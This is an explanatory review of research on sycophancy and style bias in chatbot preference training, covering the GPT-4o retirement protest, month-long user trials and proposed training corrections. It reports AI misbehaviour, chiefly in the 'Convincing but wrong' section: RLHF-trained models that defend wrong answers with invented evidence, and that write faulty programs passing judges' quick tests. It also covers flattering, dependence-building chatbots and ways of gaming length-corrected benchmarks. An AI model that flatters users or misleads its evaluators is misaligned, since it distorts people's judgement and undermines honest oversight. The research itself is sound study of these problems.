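On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The new model was less validating, and many people hated the change. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these users had needed more time to move their work and had preferred the older model's warmth. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users protested again, partly because they found its replacement cold.

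Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Some complained that GPT-5 was less creative, and others that OpenAI had taken away a choice they had paid for.

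A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), followed the protest until the end of March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini to classify 61,846 original posts. Posting peaked around the February retirement. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equal alternative. A post could count under two reasons.

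The users who protested GPT-4o's removal still wanted it after it had been the default for 451 days, which is evidence against the idea that regular users tire of a warm, flattering style. They resemble Kirk's students, who grew fonder of what they kept hearing. But Wu's posts came from only 6,270 accounts, and anyone who had tired of GPT-4o had no reason to join the protest. The protesters also weren't asking for the April update, which had lasted only a few days.

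The size of the group is uncertain. OpenAI said in January 2026 that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates the model's appeal, because only paying users had regained access and they had to select it themselves. Since September, ChatGPT had also been moving some emotional conversations to another model, whatever the user had chosen. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option, which is still a small minority.

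Surge AI, which sells human evaluations to AI developers, ran a blind comparison of the two models. Its 490 evaluators held 850 conversations on personal topics such as sensitive life advice. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties. If we treat the conversations as independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight (p ≈ 0.13), though Surge AI calls it a "clear preference".

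With the names hidden, people were almost evenly split. Much of the protesters' passion must therefore come from something a short blind test doesn't capture, possibly their history with the model, the working habits they had built around it, or anger at losing it without warning. The blind taste tests of New Coke had the same limitation.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o also doesn't show whether it was good for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) discusses research that would support treating the protest as grief over a lost companion, and quotes a researcher who warns that an emotionally attuned model can lead its users to oppose its removal. On that view, users' loyalty is part of the problem. But people also defend things that help them, and we can't tell from a social media post which kind of loyalty it expresses.

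Some users came to serious harm while they kept using ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with it in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis, since some people would have become ill anyway, but they suggest that a product can cause delayed harm without making people want to use it less. Unlike a listener who tires of a loud record and turns it off, someone whose chatbot confirms a delusion may use it more. Measuring the harm requires studies that follow users' wellbeing as well as their satisfaction.

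### Could OpenAI afford to be less flattering?

The April episode is evidence against a strict competitive trap. OpenAI withdrew the update within a few days, and neither account mentions losing users as a result. Competitive pressure became more visible after the release of GPT-5. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

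That month Altman promised a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like what people had liked about GPT-4o. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) quotes him as adding that it should use lots of emoji or act like a friend "only if you want". OpenAI later said that feedback about GPT-4o had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it gave users settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

This is the closest case so far to a company being hurt by its own restraint. But the reporting doesn't show that users left for a rival, or that reduced flattery was why GPT-5 wasn't engaging them. Users had also complained about its creativity and the loss of their old model. The settings also let each user choose a style without imposing it on everyone else, an option record labels didn't have in the loudness war.

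### What OpenAI tests now

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour or personality could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It promised to offer an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give early feedback, and to announce even subtle updates. In its first account, it had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

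OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a more direct correction. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, to discourage sycophancy as the signals that had become too weak in April once did. On a fixed set of messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast model's answers were sycophantic 69% less often for free users and 75% less often for paying ones.

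A model trained on such a score may learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scoring system recognises, so human evaluation is a useful check. Surge AI's human evaluators found a similar drop, noting some problem with sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's answers and 2% of GPT-5's. Neither comparison included the withdrawn April update.

OpenAI's later documents also cover emotional reliance, a related danger in which a user comes to depend on the chatbot in an unhealthy way. In October 2025, OpenAI said that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced undesirable responses to people in distress by 65–80%. OpenAI found that the next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October version on difficult mental health conversations, though still better than the one from August. OpenAI had also made GPT-5.1 more personable, but a small drop on one test doesn't show that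 warmth was the cause.

By 2026, the tests included long conversations with simulated users who respond to what the model writes. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant did about as well on these as GPT-5.3 Instant, with no statistically significant decline on emotional reliance. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so the scores don't show how often problems occur in ordinary use.

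These tests measure the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's policies. *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on that model's system card, criticises this kind of test for capturing only whether the model violated a policy. A reply saying that a soggy cereal café has potential could pass such a test. In its 2026 release notes for GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI wrote that problems with tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks".

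## Studies of chatbot users over time

OpenAI's simulated users can show how a chatbot behaves in a long conversation, but they can't get tired of it or attached to it, so only studies of real people can show how a chatbot's style harms them later.

Over time, a chatbot's style could bore or irritate users, mislead them, or make them dependent on it. Boredom is closest to listening fatigue, since bored users know something is wrong and can complain or switch to another chatbot. Users who believe a wrong answer may never find out it was wrong. Those who depend on a chatbot may use it more often and rate it highly, so its maker could easily mistake dependence for satisfaction.

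### A month with a warm or a cool chatbot

The best test of boredom so far is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). (Hannah Rose Kirk is a different person from the Kirk who studied college students' taste in recordings in the 1950s.) In this trial, 2,028 British adults talked with a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% of them finished. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to what they call relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had experiences and shows an interest in the user.

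To set the dose, Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal workings directly. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it chooses the next word. The researchers trained a further list of numbers, the steering vector v, which makes the answers more relationship-seeking when the model adds it to its activations:

new activations = original activations + λ × v

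At λ = 1 the model gets the full push, at λ = 0 it behaves as usual, and at λ = −1 the push is reversed. Users can't easily talk the model out of the push, as they might with a written instruction. In a check with 297 people, answers seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and stayed almost as coherent.

The table compares the warm versions (λ above 0) with the cool ones (λ below 0):

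| Rating from 0 to 100 | Average lead of the warm versions | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot is | 7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it is | 0.2 (not significant) | No significant change |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 | Fell for both, faster for the warm versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 | Rose for both, faster for the warm versions |
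| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 | No weekly ratings |

People did tire of the warm versions a little. Their engagingness ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the cool versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing of the gap came from the cool versions' gains. If both trends had continued at the same rate, the warm versions' lead would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions, but the trial ended too early to test this.

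Each participant used only one version, so the early lead didn't come from comparing two answers, and showing judges one answer at a time would not have removed it. Most of the lead disappeared over a month of use.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences used in training overestimate how much people will like this style later. The warm versions' shrinking lead supports that, but they were still slightly ahead at the end. A developer who went by first impressions would therefore have picked the more engaging model but overestimated its advantage. The cool versions were also colder than an ordinary chatbot, so these figures don't compare a warm chatbot with an unmodified one.

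People found the chatbot most engaging at a moderate level of warmth, about λ = 0.5, and liked it less at λ = 1. The researchers also used GPT-4.1 to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking rose by about 0.95 points a year on a 10-point scale. The median 2025 model matched λ = 0.28, which is still below the level people found most engaging, so developers may have been moving towards what people like.

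People grew more attached to the warm versions even as those versions became less engaging. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can want something more while liking it less. Participants with a warm version ended the month more inclined to seek companionship from AI in future. In a parallel trial, 1,506 people talked to the chatbot only once, and its warmth made no significant difference to this intention a month later, so the effect seems to require repeated use.

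The sadness is harder to interpret. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people can be sorry that something is ending without depending on it. At the end, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in the trial where people had a single conversation, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

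Over the month, 23% of participants came to like their chatbot less but felt sadder when conversations ended, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cool one, roughly one more showed this pattern, though the statistical evidence is not strong (one-sided p = 0.025). Another 59% came to like their chatbot more. The trial found a stronger wish for AI company but no detectable effect of the warm style on emotional health or loneliness, though a month may be too short for such effects to appear.

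### Agreeing with the user

Flattery could do more damage than charm, because it can change what people believe about their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, report the study of sycophancy that Schneier discussed. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on scales from 1 to 7, when it endorsed them:

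| Rating after the conversation | Effect of endorsement |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answers | +0.46 |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 |

Cheng and colleagues also examined letters that participants wrote to the other person. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproving answers, compared with 50% after endorsing ones. People often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair, so they were unlikely to suspect that it had misled them.

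These are immediate effects of one interaction, and people who say they would use a chatbot again may not do so. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of flattery, since the other chatbot disapproved. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral one because people often took neutral answers as agreement.

One of the experiments, which used imagined conflicts, also varied the tone, giving some people a warm, human-sounding answer and others a neutral, machine-like one. Tone did not significantly affect whether people thought they were right, how good they considered the answer, or whether they would return. Making a sycophantic chatbot sound less friendly would therefore probably not reduce the harm.

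In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer and did include a neutral chatbot. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about questionable personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All versions had the same instructions on tone and formatting, but the answers could still have differed in length because a second step removed validating phrases from the neutral ones.

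People felt better understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the neutral one from the start, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, by contrast, people felt less understood as the weeks passed. Perhaps agreement keeps its appeal better than jokes and claimed feelings do, but this is only a guess, because the trials also used different models and topics in different countries.

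Users of the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. Their preference for getting advice from friends and family rather than the chatbot was also 0.37 points weaker. This difference appeared early and persisted, rather than building up from week to week. The effects are small, and Ibrahim and colleagues found no effect on emotional wellbeing or intellectual humility. But users are unlikely to blame a chatbot they enjoy for feeling a little less satisfied with their friends.

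In a separate experiment, 500 people talked briefly to all three versions without knowing which was which. Of these, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. This fits the idea that people like agreement more than compliments on their questions.

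### Convincing but wrong

Preference training can also make errors harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on small models of the time. One kind answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, and another wrote programs. Human judges had three minutes to check each answer or ten to check each program, and earned more for judging correctly. The table shows how their approval changed after training, in percentage points:

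| Task | What the training rewarded | Change in approval | Change in approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Answers that Arena voters would prefer | +9.4 | +23.5 |
| Reading | Answers that judges of similar arguments would accept | +6.0 | +24.1 |
| Programming | Programs that passed two simple tests | +14.3 | +18.3 |

The answers and programs were barely more correct than before. The reading models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and the programming model wrote faulty programs that passed the judges' own tests. The programming reward didn't come from preference votes, so this weakness may affect any reward that relies on a quick check.

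The judges saw one answer at a time, which suggests that the problem here was haste rather than comparison. Wen and colleagues didn't follow anyone afterwards, but in ordinary use, someone who accepts a faulty program after ten minutes might discover the fault weeks later, or never.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such later harms in real use. They had a model classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 to find those that could weaken users' judgement. For example, the chatbot might confirm a false belief, rule on who was morally in the wrong, or write a message to a partner that the user sends unchanged. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which the chatbot could seriously distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations.

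Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to weaken users' judgement received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted, then expressed regret with remarks like "it wasn't me". Ratings were above average when users had adopted false beliefs, and most users who had acted on such beliefs still held them.

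This is good evidence that satisfied users may have been misled, but it can't show that a particular style misled them. Sharma and colleagues only observed use, and they looked at each conversation separately, so they missed anyone who regretted a message later and didn't return to say so. The ratings covered whole conversations, so some users had probably begun to regret a message before they voted. The classification is also rough. Over 95% of the model's labels were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

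Training may not amplify users' preference for answers that weaken their judgement. Sharma and colleagues had a reward model choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial requests. The answers it chose were about as likely to weaken the user's judgement as the others. The model didn't discourage such answers, but it favoured them less than the users' thumbs ratings would suggest.

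In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants rated a chatbot's answers immediately and again after acting on them. They often changed their ratings, especially for accuracy and relevance, so a first rating doesn't capture everything that matters to users, whether or not it is too generous.

Simply changing the question can change people's votes. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared four models' usual answers to subjective personal questions with answers from versions retrained to sound less like an oracle. People chose the retrained model's answer 46% of the time by default, and 53% of the time when they considered the answers with self-discovery in mind. The difference is modest, but it changed which kind of answer people chose more often. Thinking briefly about a long-term goal is also different from living with the advice.

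### What return visits can show

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) found that users who gave more thumbs up or "love" reactions were more likely to still be using the product 14 days later, even after controlling for how much they used it on the first day. Instant approval is therefore somewhat informative about lasting appeal. This doesn't show that the approved answers brought people back, because people who already like a chatbot are likely both to praise it and to return.

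Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, tested a new version of Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work. They trained the new version on 26 predictions about users' behaviour, such as whether a user would express an insight, complain or come back. They then compared it with the existing version in a three-week live test, with about 6,700 users for each. The new version raised the share of users who returned after a day by 2.15 percentage points and the share who returned after a week by 2.60. The two versions could have differed in many ways, so the result can't be attributed to length, formatting or tone.

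Zhu and colleagues had first tried different rewards on simulated users. Rewarding answers only for how likely users were to agree with them produced 95% of the predicted gain in return visits that the full set of signals produced, so a company that looked only at return visits would have seen little difference between the two rewards. But the simulated users wrote shorter messages under the agreement-only reward, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as a sign that people would open up less.

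In one of these attempts, Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning with the full set of signals, and the chatbot's average reply grew from 116 to 253 words with little useful content added. So training on predictions of users' later behaviour can also produce padding. Another method, which gives less weight to extra length, produced about the same predicted gain in return visits (7.7 points against 7.4). Slingshot AI didn't release the wordy version, so we don't know whether real users would have minded it.

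Bored users tend to leave, so return visits are a fair test of boredom. But dependent users come back too, and OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update had done well on this measure. To tell whether users return because they are dependent or because the product is useful, a company needs evidence about how they are doing. Zhu and colleagues cite research that links heavier use of the app Ash to greater improvement in symptoms of depression. This is encouraging, but people who are recovering may also find it easier to keep using an app.

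### Length, formatting and tone over time

None of these studies changed only the length or formatting of answers and then followed the same users for weeks, which would best test the loudness-war charge. The two long trials of style varied personality and agreement. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a 28-day trial of daily ChatGPT use, varied tone by giving some people an expressive speaking voice and others a neutral one. These trials also didn't measure irritation with stock phrases that people recognise as AI writing. That irritation could build up separately, since people meet the same phrases in emails and articles as well as in chatbot answers.

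Smaller experiments provide some hints. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a pilot for a long-term study of exercise coaching. People found a chatbot without empathy more enjoyable and satisfying than one that expressed empathy in every message. They also rated the empathetic chatbot slightly less natural, which the researchers attribute partly to its longer replies. Only eight people rated the chatbot without empathy, so this is weak evidence. In *Mind the Style* (2026), a chatbot's communication style had no significant effect on the number or length of the messages people sent it.

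People may also care less about style when they use a chatbot than when they read someone else's conversation with one. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reviews research in which readers of a finished dialogue found a sympathetic chatbot more caring, while people who used a live chatbot showed no overall effect. In other experiments, an informal style made customer-service chatbots seem warmer but didn't change how people rated the interaction overall. Paid judges also read other people's conversations, so their votes could overstate how much users value warmth.

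Other evidence suggests that users don't generally get tired of chatbots or of a warm style. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over several sessions and found that they considered the chatbot increasingly competent, whether or not it adapted to them. They rated its answers about equally appropriate throughout. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm versions kept part of their lead for a month, and the users who protested the loss of GPT-4o had stayed attached to it for more than a month.

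There is less evidence about whether detailed answers keep their value. In most of the experiments reviewed in *Why Bother Me Again?*, the better setting depended on the question, the circumstances and the user's prior knowledge. In a test of a working voice assistant, no style of reply was best overall. A long explanation might therefore remain useful to a beginner for months but annoy an expert with the same question from the first day.

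## Proposed corrections to preference training

Preference training involves showing a judge two answers, asking a question about them, turning the reply into a score and training the chatbot on that score. Researchers have tried to correct each of these steps without waiting for a long study of how style affects users.

### Matching answers before the vote

The closest equivalent to loudness normalisation is matching two answers in length or style before the judge compares them. Style control instead adjusts the ranking after the judge has compared the unaltered answers.

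Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried matching for length. They started from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model's answers to 805 requests compete with GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the same requests. GPT-4 Turbo's answers average 364 words, and a model faces the same ones however much or little it writes. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write five more sets of answers, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000, and compared each tested answer with the one from its own length band. Twenty-five people from the tech industry who knew language models well judged both kinds of comparison. The table shows how often they chose the tested answer:

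| Tested answers | Against the usual opponent | Against an opponent from the same length band |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, told to be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, told to be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, told to be concise | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, told to be detailed | 46.1% | 42.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, told to be concise | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, told to be detailed | 45.5% | 40.0% |

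When GPT-4 Turbo competed with itself, matching opponents by length removed about half of both the concise answers' disadvantage and the detailed answers' advantage. The length bands were wide, which may explain some of the remaining difference. Opponents in the shortest band averaged 146 words, so a 50-word answer could still face one three times as long. Matching barely reduced the disadvantage of concise answers from Llama and Qwen, but those answers may also have had worse content than GPT-4 Turbo's.

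Matching also brought a model judge's verdicts closer to those of people. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, win rates differed from the human ones by 2.3 to 5.4 percentage points in the ordinary comparisons, but by no more than 1.2 points in the matched ones. Model judges often favor longer responses more than people do, and matching reduces the effect of that preference.

Hu and colleagues then used the method to check how much of DPO's benefit comes from length. They tested three sizes of Tülu 2, an open model whose answers DPO had made 39–45% longer. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, DPO raised the win rate by 4.7 to 8.3 points in ordinary comparisons and by 3.2 to 7.0 points in matched ones. The opponents in the two kinds of comparison differ in strength, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the gain seems to remain in the matched comparisons.

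Matching the style of two answers requires rewriting. *Fairness or Fluency?*, a 2026 study of bias in model judges, describes a procedure in which GPT-4.1 rewrites a model's own answer to a question as two versions that keep its style and differ only in substance. This suits questions with short, definite answers, but substance is much harder to separate from style in an open-ended explanation.

There is some evidence that restyling answers changes judges' verdicts. Model judges tend to favour their own answers, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that this bias weakened after the researchers rewrote the answers in another style. On the paper's measure, it fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some bias remained, perhaps because the judges also recognised or preferred the content.

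To correct for formatting, a developer could show both answers as plain text. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) recommends making the format uniform before a model judges the answers, but does not test this. Four of the five judge models in that study chose a Markdown version (with headings, lists and bold type) over plain prose with the same content in 73–97% of 30 pairs. Two people chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, which is consistent with no preference in a sample this small.

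Some researchers rely on instructions instead. The human judges in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) saw answers as raw Markdown, with asterisks for bold type and hash signs for headings, and were told to judge the content rather than the presentation. But heavily formatted answers look cluttered in raw Markdown, so this method could turn a preference for formatting into a preference against it.

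The main objection to matching is that halving an answer's length requires deciding what to leave out, whereas a music player can turn a record down without changing a note. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting an answer to a given length may change its meaning or quality. Removing a table's formatting may also make the answer harder to use, in which case the judges would be evaluating a worse version than users will see.

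### Correcting the score afterwards

AlpacaEval's developers originally left length uncorrected because people had shown similar biases in the data they examined. Once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, it became clear that a model could exploit the judge's liking for length much further than it could have exploited people's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimated what each model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as its opponent's. They fitted this formula to the judge's verdicts:

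P(model wins) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ)

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the opponent, and d is the difference in length between the two answers, which the formula divides by its standard deviation s. The tanh function makes each additional standard deviation of length count for less. The first adds 0.76, the second 0.20 and the third 0.03. The number φ measures how much length sways the judge for this model. The last term allows for some requests being harder than others. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted chances of winning over all 805 requests.

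The correction made the benchmark harder to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers had ranged from 22.9% with a prompt to be concise to 64.3% with a prompt to be detailed. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%.

The length correction also seems to have made the ranking agree better with people. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena did not yet correct its ranking for length, and the human votes behind it probably contained some length bias. The correction likely improved agreement anyway because GPT-4 Turbo's bias was so much larger than people's that removing it entirely matched their votes better than leaving it in.

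A correction like this creates a new way to cheat. Someone could cut a model's bad answers to a few characters and leave only its best answers at full length. The formula would then attribute the losses to brevity and predict that the model would do well at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the win rate was 3.7% before correction and 25.9% after. They added a safeguard that limits how much the formula can attribute to length, which reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

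*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises a related objection that applies to honest models too. The method can estimate the effect of length reliably only if a model's answers vary in length, and AlpacaEval doesn't check that they do. If every answer is short, the formula has to extrapolate the model's performance to a length it never uses.

The human votes that Hu and colleagues collected suggest that this is a real problem. For the detailed answers, the length-controlled score was within 4 points of the human win rate in matched comparisons. For the concise answers it was far too high, at 25.7% for Llama and 31.0% for Qwen, when people chose them in only 7.2% and 8.6% of matched pairs. The matched figures may be a little low because the opponents' answers were probably still longer, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of around 20 points. Hu and colleagues'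 own criticism is less fair, because they fault the score for differing from people's votes in unmatched comparisons, which it isn't meant to predict.

AlpacaEval is still well known and perhaps still used. Soumik listed it among the major benchmarks in April 2026. However, its standard opponent and judge date from 2023, so it probably helps little in distinguishing the best current models. The idea of estimating a style effect and removing it has lasted better. Arena's style control works this way, and *WorldPM* (2025) uses a similar adjustment to test models of human preferences.

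### Penalties in training

Correcting a leaderboard doesn't change a chatbot unless its developer trains for that leaderboard. Penalizing long answers during training is more direct. Suppose two answers have the same content, but one is 100 tokens longer and 60% of judges choose it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their scores differ by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, so subtracting that amount from the longer answer's score makes the scores equal. If the reference model writes each kind of answer half the time and β is 0.1, this penalty reduces the share of long answers after training from 98% to 50%.

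The penalty is the same whatever the judges' reasons for voting. If 60% of judges chose the longer answer because it warned that two medicines are dangerous together, subtracting ln 1.5 cancels a deserved advantage. The error grows if the penalty is proportional to length. An answer with 500 extra tokens loses about 2.03 points and has to win more than 88% of the votes before training favours it.

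| What the extra text contains | Extra tokens | Votes for the longer answer | Long answers after training, no penalty | Long answers after training, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 100 | 60% | 98% | 50% |
| A necessary warning | 100 | 60% | 98% | 50% |
| Full instructions | 500 | 80% | over 99.99% | 0.2% |

In the last row, four out of five judges want the full instructions, but the trained chatbot almost never gives them. A developer would presumably notice a mismatch this extreme and choose a smaller penalty, which would leave some of the padding.

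Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, added a proportional penalty to DPO. The training target becomes

expected reward − α × length − β × (divergence from the reference model)

where α is the penalty per token. In practice, the chatbot then learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer won and less from pairs in which the longer one did.

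Park and colleagues tested this on small models with 2.8 billion parameters and two sets of human votes. The winning answers in the data were only slightly longer than the losing ones (79.6 versus 75.7 tokens for conversations, and 37.9 versus 35.2 for summaries of Reddit posts). Ordinary DPO still produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. With the penalty, the answers stayed much closer to their original length.

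Raising β also keeps answers short, but it limits every other change that training makes. Park and colleagues compared models whose answers had the same average length. Those trained with a length penalty and a low β outperformed those with a high β and no penalty by close to 20% on conversations and 15% on summaries. The judge was GPT-4, which tends to rate long answers higher, but neither model had an advantage in average length.

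They also looked for the source of the extra length. The scores implied by the trained chatbot had little or no connection with length for answers in the original data, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in scores for the chatbot's own new answers. Collecting votes on matched pairs may therefore not solve the problem, because a model could learn from data with no length bias and still favour length when it writes answers unlike any in the data.

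In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate length from quality inside the reward model. Their model gives each answer two scores and predicts the votes from their sum. Training pushes one score to follow length as closely as possible and the other to have no correlation with it. Developers then discard the length score and train the chatbot on the other. Zhang and colleagues later used two scores in a similar way for bold type and lists.

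The method nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length, and accuracy on held-out votes fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. That small change hides two larger ones:

| Held-out pairs | Ordinary reward model | Quality score only |
|---|---|---|
| The longer answer won | 86.8% correct | 82.4% correct |
| The shorter answer won | 39.3% correct | 45.4% correct |

The loss in the first row may not reflect worse judgement, because a model that favours length gets many of these pairs right without assessing their content. But the second row shows that the correction was incomplete. Even with the length score removed, the model picked the longer answer in more than half of the pairs where people had chosen the shorter one. Longer answers may have other features that the model had learned to favour.

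Eight college students compared chatbots trained on the quality score with chatbots trained on an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty. The chatbots in each comparison wrote answers of about the same average length. The students preferred the quality-score version at all three lengths tested. Their instructions asked them to consider brevity and directness, so the result may not apply to people who judge without those instructions.

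*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's formula is sensitive to length, and presents a modified version that shortened answers by 10–40% while improving performance. *WorldPM* suggests that scale may also help, since its preference models relied less on style as they grew and received more training data.

*BiasReducer* (2026), a correction for reward models, includes a useful test drawn from real Arena votes. In every pair, the voter chose the shorter answer over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always picked the shorter answer would get a perfect score, so the results need to be read alongside accuracy on pairs where the longer answer won, as in the ODIN table.

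### Judging with hindsight

Which answer people choose can depend on what they are asked to judge. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They thought the ordinary AI answer looked less human in 93.3% of comparisons, yet chose it as the one they would like or endorse in 60.4%. Answering one question may have influenced their response to the other, but a developer can't assume that one kind of vote measures everything people care about.

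*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead changes what the judge knows. Its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the judge a likely outcome of following the chatbot's advice before asking for a preference. Ordinary judges have to predict the outcome, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by making false promises. If another model simulates the outcome without seeing what the chatbot said, the chatbot gains nothing from overpromising.

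In the main experiment, Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models as shopping chatbots. The chatbot could see the features of three products, such as whether a television had 8K resolution, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger model played the customer and made the choices used for training. One version of the chatbot learned from choices made right after the conversation, and the other from choices made after the simulated customer had bought a product and found out whether it met the customer's requirement.

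Two hundred people then tested the two chatbots and rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could return the product, and a return counted as regret. The benefit score was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

| Training feedback | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Average benefit | Regret rate |
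|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| With hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so a vote at that point would not have revealed the difference. On average, customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback would have been better off buying nothing. The simulated judges made pairwise choices in both versions, so the improvement came from the information they were given, not from dropping pairwise comparison.

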